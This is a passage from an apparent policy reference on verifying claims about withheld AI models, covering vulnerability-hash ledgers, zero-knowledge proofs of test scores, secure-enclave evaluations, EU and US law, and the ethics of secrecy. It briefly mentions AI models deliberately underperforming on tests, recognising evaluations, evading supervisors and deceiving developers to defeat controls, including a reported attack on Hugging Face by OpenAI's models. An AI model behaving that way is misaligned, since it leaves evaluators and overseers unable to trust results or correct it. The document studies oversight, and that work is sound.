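Anthropic has kept a public ledger of such commitments since May 2026. The ledger lists a hash, made with the standard function SHA-3-512, for each flaw that Anthropic has reported to a maintainer or plans to report. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the underlying document so that readers can check it against the hash. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and 629 of those flaws had known repairs.

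Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The list does not include a random string. This probably matters little for a full report, since nobody could guess several paragraphs word for word. But Anthropic leaves unknown fields empty, so a sparse report would be easier to guess, and adding a random string would take almost no effort.

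The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says that it can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the day the hash became public, and they need a dated copy of the ledger to establish it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in two large batches, so a hash could appear long after the discovery. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but anyone who saved the ledger can repeat his counts.

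Even with a reliable date, a matching hash shows only that Anthropic had the report by then, not that it found the flaw first. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them. The listed fields also don't include which model found the flaw, what instructions it received or how much people helped. The dashboard's totals combine flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview with those found by other Claude models. Anthropic justified withholding Mythos Preview partly on the grounds that it found flaws without human steering, which the ledger can't confirm. Anthropic could also hash transcripts of the model's work, though a developer can edit a transcript before hashing it.

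Hashing a severity rating doesn't make the rating correct either. Outside security firms working with Anthropic rated 1,868 of the flaws and agreed exactly with Claude on 88% of them, but they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical. Maintainers were even more sceptical. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers called 51.3% critical or high. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not see. That may well be right, but anyone who took Claude's ratings at face value would still overestimate the danger.

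The ledger also leaves a lot out. By November, Claude had identified 37,966 possible flaws, about five times the number of entries. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed, which partly supplies the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie said in April was missing. But Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rate may be different for the rest. It also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check.

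A dishonest developer could commit to many contradictory claims and later reveal only those that came true. Under its rules, Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash and by marking the ones it withdraws. In September Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 repaired flaws. Some withdrawals are innocent, since editing a report creates a new hash and retires the old one. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can count these claims but not read them.

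A hash doesn't oblige anyone to reveal the document. In June, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten entries were already past Anthropic's 90-day limit and that the FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing. Anthropic had listed the flaw by November.

Commitments are also only as strong as the hash function they use, and AI models are getting better at attacking cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview greatly improved the best attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model also found small improvements to attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. None of these attacks affects systems now in use, and Anthropic reported no attack on SHA-3.

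### Proving a test score

A developer can commit to a model in the same way as to a report, because the weights are a long list of numbers. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that the committed weights produced a particular test score, without revealing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented the first complete demonstration that could handle many kinds of model. It works as follows:

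1. The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of equations. It publishes a hash of the weights and a small key for checking proofs.
2. The developer runs the model on every question in a public test.
3. For each answer, it computes a proof that weights with the published hash give that answer to that question.
4. It publishes all the answers with their proofs, or combines them into one proof of the overall score.
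5. Anyone can check the proofs with the key, without seeing the weights.

A developer that invents an answer can't produce a valid proof of it. Checking is quick, but producing the proofs is slow and takes a great deal of memory, as South and colleagues found with several small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Data needed to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
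| Simple digit recogniser | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

Proving one output of the language model, a single token, took about 46 minutes. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than three days, although several machines could divide the work.

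Later systems are much faster. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, 500 test questions with one run each would take about five days on one machine. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by the model's layers, so no single proof has to cover the whole calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead addresses claims about how a developer trained its model. It also covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it estimates the proving time for each by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. Thirteen billion parameters is still small, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 30 times as many.

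If such proofs keep getting easier to produce, they would suit a claim that a model is dangerous better than a claim that a product is safe. To show that a dangerous ability exists, a developer only has to prove that some model in its possession earned the score. To reassure customers, it must also prove that they are using the same model. A developer could cheat on a public test by committing to a model that has memorised the answers. To prevent this, it should publish the hash of the weights before somebody else chooses the questions. Outsiders could then test an ability without any access to the model, contrary to the assumption at the start of this reference.

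This kind of proof works best for questions with short, fixed answers. The hacking tests that worried Anthropic and Britain's AISI involve long sequences of actions on a simulated network. A proof of the model's calculations would not cover how the network responded, so the developer would have to prove that too. South and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with programming tests, where the developer would also need to prove what happened when the model's code ran.

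If the answers are secret, outsiders cannot look through them for patterns that the test was not designed to find, as they could if the developer published every answer with its proof. For example, a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy may do much worse on some groups of people. In a hacking test, though, the answers might be working attacks, so the developer would publish only the overall score.

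### Evaluators have secrets too

South and colleagues' method protects the developer but lets it see every question in the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need protection too. They describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. For instance, the evaluator may need to examine the weights, while the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The developer can get that assurance most easily by watching the tests, but it then sees the questions.

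Evaluators have several reasons to hide their questions. A developer that records them may later train on them, even by accident, which would spoil the test. Questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows exactly what a test measures can also improve the score without improving the behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and could substitute a different version of the model.

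Most outside evaluators send their questions through the developer's API, where the developer can read them. Some developers promise certain customers not to store their data, but evaluators can't check this. As a result, some evaluators withhold their best questions, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with Claude Fable 5.

Keeping an evaluation's methods secret from the developer can also make the evaluation worse, since developers often know best how to bring out what a model can do. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information and access, even if evaluators then spend some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. That extra time seems acceptable when the purpose is to check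 the developer's claims.

### Testing inside a sealed processor

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't see inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, hashes the software in the enclave and signs the hash.

Before sending anything, the developer and the evaluator each check the signed hash against the software they have agreed to run. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions. The software runs the test, releases only the agreed results, and deletes the rest. This is convincing only if both sides know what the software does. Ideally it is open source, and either side can rebuild it and get the same hash.

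Anthropic and AISI tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. The process took 28 minutes, all but 71 seconds of it spent preparing and approving the test. The evaluator could also see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) counted the trial among several demonstrations that had brought routine outside scrutiny "within reach". That was optimistic, since neither Anthropic nor AISI had yet used the system with a model or test that was actually secret.

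In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a language model inside an enclave. They ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used did not support the graphics chips that normally run language models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Moving from the graphics chip to ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version, so an audit of a compressed copy may understate what the original can do.

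Newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) describes the first test that used enclaves to protect real secrets on both sides. Evaluators from the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

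The second half of that claim still depended on trusting Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. In this test, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running. Some of the model's software was secret, so AVERI couldn't confirm that this software had no way of sending the questions out. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and say that AVERI knew about the secret software and accepted the arrangement. The evaluators could close much of the gap by using another company's cloud and having someone else verify the report.

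The test showed that two organisations could make the arrangement work, but the paper does not give the model's scores. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was already on sale and small enough to run on one chip. Trask and colleagues have not yet tried the arrangement with the largest models, which need many chips working together. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

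Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which result to trust. But this puts copies of the weights and the questions in more places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

### The right test and the right model

All these methods can show that someone ran a computation as stated, but not that the test was worth running. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model deliberately performs badly on a hacking test, its developer could still produce a valid proof of the low score. A hash of the weights also leaves out the filters and tools around a model. These can change what users can do with it, so a developer would have to commit to them separately.

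The model that passed a test may not be the one in use. AISI, for example, tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing partners received. Anthropic could have published a hash of each version's weights without revealing anything about them. An enclave could then have certified which version AISI tested, and people comparing the results would have noticed the difference.

Schnabl and colleagues extend this to everyday use by also running the model inside an enclave when it answers customers. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the weights and their audit result, so a customer can confirm that the audited model produced it. The developer has to run its whole service this way, which would be expensive at the prices the researchers measured.

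An internal-only model has no customers to check its replies. Its developer could prove that one set of weights had passed every test and still use a different set for its own research. To rule this out, an independent inspector would have to check which models are running on the company's computers. An enclave is not enough, because it can be used to verify only the software inside it.

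## What does the law require of a developer that withholds a model?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their inspectors and could stop inviting them. A law can instead require a developer to report, but only once something triggers the duty. If training a model or using it inside the company triggers the duty, it still applies when the developer withholds the model, but if only release triggers it, the developer can avoid reporting by not releasing the model.

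Restricted access generally counts as release. In both the European Union and California, the test is whether anyone outside the company may use the model, regardless of how many people that is. Anthropic could not have avoided these rules merely by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to 50 organisations. It is harder to determine whether the rules cover models used only inside the company.

### The European market

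The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its duties for general-purpose models on "providers", meaning companies that place such models on the market. A company does this when it first makes a model available on the Union market, and a free model counts if the company supplies it as part of its business. Supplying a model to one customer in Lisbon therefore places it on the market, but offering it only to organisations in the United States does not.

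Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. One covers models that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The other, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as ending once a model is used at all, inside or outside the company. On that reading, the exemption covers training and testing but stops once the developer's staff rely on the model for ordinary work. If they use it to build the next commercial model, the developer might claim the first exemption instead, though "sole purpose" would be hard to argue. Even if neither exemption applies, Apollo Research considers it uncertain whether the rules for general-purpose models cover internal use.

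The uncertainty comes largely from *Recital 97* of the European Union's AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. According to the recital, the duties apply once a model is on the market. They do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the most advanced internal-only models would easily qualify.

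A developer can argue that "always" means always after market placement, since a company that has placed nothing on the market is not a provider. A regulator can reply that the word would then add very little. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports a position between these. It treats a model as on the market if the developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service, and the exception for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the Union. A developer that gave its engineers in Dublin a coding assistant built on an unreleased model might therefore owe the full set of duties, but would probably owe none if it confined the assistant to San Francisco.

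A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has stronger powers than any voluntary evaluator. It can demand documents, examine the model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act agree to do some of this work earlier, by evaluating models at set points during development. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, explaining the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The public gets a summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Article 78 also requires officials to protect trade secrets and sensitive security information, so the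 public may know that the AI Office has examined a model without knowing what it found.

### California's two kinds of report

*California SB 53* (2025) separates public from confidential reporting more clearly. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they find and manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines by examples such as a cyberattack without human oversight that does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people supervising it. The duty to publish the framework starts with training, so a company cannot avoid it by releasing nothing.

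The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new model. Large developers must summarise in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part in the assessments. A system card that contains this information is enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this requirement with the European duty to report to regulators.

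A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing was a deployment because the partners wanted to secure their own software. Letting METR or Britain's AISI test a model does not count as deployment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it, so the company never had to publish a transparency report on it, although the public had an obvious interest in what had gone wrong.

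A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access even among its own staff. The legislature's reason is that disclosing the documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is plausible for a description of how a model escaped its controls, but less convincing for, say, the number of unreleased models a company has assessed.

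The summary's usefulness also depends on the quality of the assessment behind it. The statute does not specify which tests a developer must run on an internal-only model. It requires the developer to follow its own framework, so a company with a vague framework has less to report. The law also does not give the office a right to use the model.

A developer must separately report a serious incident to the office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must state whether the incident involved internal use. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The California State Assembly recorded that amendments had limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

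Nobody reported a death or injury from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The reporting category that fits the attack best covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the company concluded that its agents had done this.

### False danger claims and frightened employees

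SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether they overstate the risk or understate it. A company could break the law by announcing that it was withholding a model because the model could shut down a power grid, when its own tests had shown nothing of the kind. It could also break the law by hiding such a test result and calling the model harmless. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

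Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and would need evidence from inside the company to do so. The law protects employees who could supply it if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

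This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the people who spoke to Axios in November or the OpenAI employees who believed they were dismissed over their dealings with evaluators. California's general whistleblower law still applies to employees outside the protected group. Contractors have less protection because the legislature removed them from this part of the bill.

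The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine itself can hardly deter a company of that size, but a public lawsuit by the attorney general and the documents released in court might.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the same models escape public reporting in both states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). However, New York has a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services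 that can make further rules, so it could later ask for more information about internal models without a new statute.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach outside assessment and report how much of it took place, but neither the framework nor the transparency report obliges them to hire an outside auditor. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two California bills deal with the auditors. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would let private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify developers. Either could make it easier to tell a careful inspector from a lenient one, but neither would by itself require a developer to let an inspector in.

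### A voluntary test and a compulsory order

The federal government began with a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

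By its own terms, the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. Its 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so a developer with no plan to release a model has no date to count from. That developer may still ask officials to classify a model in development. In either case the public learns little, because the test is classified, access comes with nondisclosure terms, and officials share results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

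Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires. In *License to Model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the June scheme can be when the government is willing to issue such letters. The question is fair, because two weeks after the letter OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to.

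The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq). The first, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

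To use these powers, the department had to treat the model as controlled technology and a foreigner's use of it as an export. Both steps were new. Earlier rules had covered model weights rather than models as such, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no code or technology. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

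Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's most likely reply, which is that access may eventually give away part of the technology, because someone who sends a model enough questions can train another model on the answers. But programmers can also work back from a finished program to something like its source code, and the regulations still do not treat showing a foreigner the program as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". The department also applied a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to every foreign national, without explaining which military uses it had in mind.

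Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, and considers the weights the clearest fit for export control. A developer that lets a foreign employee handle the weights may be exporting them under the law, even if neither the employee nor the weights leave California. American export control law can therefore apply to a model that its developer never releases.

### What the government had to explain

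Only the government could fully explain the June order, but the law required it to explain very little. The government sent the letter to Anthropic confidentially, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

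Officials had some reasons for secrecy and speed. Publishing a working jailbreak would have helped people use it. A senior White House official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But officials could have published the legal grounds for the controls and the standard they were applying without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

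A court might have obtained a fuller explanation. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Legion dropped the case. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the department could argue again that it is.

The department withdrew the controls in another letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the withdrawal was based on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a filter that it said blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and government testers at CAISI called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances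 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

Spencer Fane's complaint about process is strong, even though the firm represented Legion and so had reason to find fault. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) warns that separate enforcement decisions can add up to a rule that nobody has publicly proposed. Other developers could learn from the episode that a jailbreak might get a model taken off the market, but not how serious the jailbreak would have to be.

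### What investors learn

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the American public to disclose the facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, whether they concern a released model or an internal one. Anthropic came under these rules when it prepared to list its shares, which began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages on risk. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that risks took up about 80 of 261 pages in an earlier draft, compared with 38 of 277 in the draft from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Long warnings also protect a company from lawsuits, so the page count is poor evidence of candour. Thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear costs for safety.

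Some of Anthropic's warnings to investors are relevant to withheld models. The company said that its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that some abilities may be discovered only after a model is in use and has caused a serious incident. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. These statements weaken any assurance the company gives about its internal models, because its own tests may miss something important. But they concern its models in general, so an investor can't use them to find out what a particular unreleased model does.

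Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier", so withholding a model can matter to shareholders. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was holding back some launches, but the law did not necessarily require him to do so that day. Listed companies must report certain events within days, including serious cybersecurity incidents, but a postponed product is not on the list. If the delay were likely to affect revenue materially, the company would have to discuss it in its regular financial reports.

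If a listed company makes a misleading public claim about a model's dangers, investors who lost money can sue. A federal appeals court held in 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that a company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Shareholders do not need the attorney general's permission to sue, and they can demand internal documents if their case survives the early stages. Such a lawsuit may be a more serious threat than California's fine.

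But the law protects investors' money, not the people a model might harm. SB 53, by contrast, expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage it counts. Shareholders also have little direct control over Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a single share, held by a company of the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Ordinary shareholders can sell or sue, but they can't outvote the founders over whether to release a model.

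### Reporting to an authority, and answering to the public

The European Commission comes closest to what Bovens calls a forum, because it can question a provider, examine the model and impose a fine. The public depends on the Commission much as it depends on METR in Anthropic's case, but Europeans can hold the Commission to account through the European Parliament.

California's office is a weaker forum for internal-only models. The law allows state officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, and from 2027 it requires yearly public reports with anonymised totals, but it has no such provisions for the summaries of risk from internal use. If a developer told the office every three months that an unreleased model was becoming more dangerous, the office would have no duty under the statute to tell anyone else. The public would know only what the developer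 had promised in its published framework, even though the developer had complied fully with the law.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Placing a model on the Union market; internal use is disputed | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly not; some summaries under the Code of Practice |
| SB 53, risk framework | Training a very large model, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
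| SB 53, transparency report | Making a model available to a third party for use | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| SB 53, incident report | A critical safety incident, including during internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |
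| RAISE Act, transparency report | Deployment, from 1 January 2027 | Everyone | Yes |
| June 2026 executive order | The developer's choice to take part, normally before a planned release | National security and cybersecurity agencies | No |
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department's decision that an export needs a licence | The company concerned | In June 2026, only through Bloomberg |
| US securities law | Importance to a reasonable investor, for companies selling shares to the public | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes |

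## What reasons does a developer owe the public, and how much do they achieve?

California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the public why it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company gave a reason. Much of what people know about withheld models comes from voluntary explanations like this one, which outsiders can rarely check. The long debate about government secrets helps clarify whether a developer owes the public an explanation and what a good one would contain.

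### When a secret can be justified

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct. In the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), actions that bear on other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle someone acts on. One of Kant's examples was a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land separates parts of its own territory. If the large state announced its principle, small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust.

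The test allows secret actions as long as the principle behind them could be public. Police must keep the date of a raid on the mafia secret, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. A developer can likewise say that it withholds any model whose release would let people do serious harm, and the policy will work just as well. A company could not announce a policy of calling models dangerous to hide a shortage of computing power, because nobody would then believe its warnings.

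A company can nearly always pass the test by describing its principle more vaguely. "We hold products back when we have good reason to" would cover both honest and dishonest companies. Passing also proves little, since Kant meant the test only to identify wrongs. And a powerful enough actor can announce almost anything and still pass. If no neighbour could resist the large state, publicity would not frustrate its plan. The encyclopedia favours a refinement by the philosopher David Luban, under which failing the test counts against a principle only if the people who would frustrate it have some moral grounds for doing so. Customers who stop believing a deceptive company have such grounds, unlike mafiosi who hide from the police.

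Sissela Bok took a more practical approach in her book *Secrets* (1982). *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) summarises three uses of secrecy that Bok thought valuable to a society. Officials can think a plan through before anyone sees it, keep the advantage of surprise, and protect confidential information about private citizens. AI developers may similarly want to debate a release frankly, keep a software flaw quiet until its maintainer has repaired it, and protect their users' data. But the first two needs don't justify keeping a model secret indefinitely, because the first mostly ends when the company has made its decision and the second ends with the repair.

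The political scientist Dennis Thompson began his article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) with the dilemma that citizens should be able to judge what their government does, but with some policies, in a phrase Chinen quotes, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* identifies two arguments in Thompson's defence of such secrets. The first is that the secrecy is necessary, and the second is that there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that people can openly debate the decision to keep the secret without seeing what it contains. For example, citizens can argue about whether police should make surprise raids without knowing when the next one is. Similarly, people can discuss when a company may withhold a model, for how long and under whose review, without seeing a working attack.

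### Secrets that people know about

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. When a secret is shallow, people know that someone is keeping something from them but not what it is. When it is deep, they don't know that there is anything to ask about. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

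By these measures, Claude Mythos Preview was a shallow secret from the day Anthropic announced it. The public then knew its name, what it could do and why most people could not use it, although Anthropic's staff had begun using it six weeks earlier. The Claude models that Anthropic held back on 30 November are a deeper secret, because the public knows roughly why the company postponed them but not their names or test results. The internal models that Axios's sources described that month were an even deeper secret until those sources spoke.

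Who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, they will probably think alike. If they tell a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, the lawyers may object and stop the plot, even though the public still knows nothing. A company that tells METR or Britain's AISI about an internal-only model gains a similar check, which it would not gain by telling another hundred of its own engineers.

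Pozen thinks deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. A public can agree in advance to let officials keep certain kinds of secrets, then learn the details and judge the results later, but it cannot sensibly agree to secrets it will never learn about. Officials who keep a deep secret may sincerely believe the public would approve, but they have little basis for thinking so, because they cannot ask without making the secret shallower. A developer that quietly uses a powerful model for its own research is in the same position.

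He also explains that freedom of information laws help little because someone has to request a document, and nobody requests one they have never heard of. He prefers rules that make officials disclose certain facts without being asked, and mentions Sweden, where government departments keep a register of their documents, including some that the public cannot read. An AI company could keep a public register of its largest models, showing when it finished training each one, whether staff use it, and whether the company is withholding it as dangerous. Competitors would learn something about how fast the company is progressing, but a hacker would learn very little.

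Pozen admits that disclosures of this kind are often too general to allow real scrutiny, usually come after the fact, and give the recipients no chance to reply. He would add consultation, requiring those keeping the secret to explain and defend a plan to outsiders before settling it. He also accepts that deep secrecy is less objectionable in an emergency, when the aim is narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would do severe damage, and officials admit what they did as soon as they can. A company might meet those conditions for a few days after discovering, for example, that a model could break a common kind of encryption, but it would struggle to meet them for a model it uses every day to build the next one.

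### The secret-keeper holds the evidence

Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) contains the most serious objection to Thompson's solution: the people who keep secrets also control the evidence for keeping them. Suppose the public debates whether companies should withhold models that are good at hacking. To reach a sensible view, people need to know how good the models are and how much damage they could do, but the companies hold most of that evidence. If a company exaggerates, the public will reach the wrong conclusion even in an open debate.

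*Secrets and Leaks* extends an argument about elections from an earlier article, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Voters cannot hold officials to account without information about their performance. Public opinion is a weak check for the same reason, because people need information to form opinions of their own. A committee that reviews the secrets for voters helps less than it seems to, Sagar argues, because it also works in secret and voters cannot tell whether it is doing its job. He concludes that leaks are often the most effective check in practice, although the public cannot examine the motives of leakers and reporters either. The November report in Axios fits this description well because its sources were unnamed.

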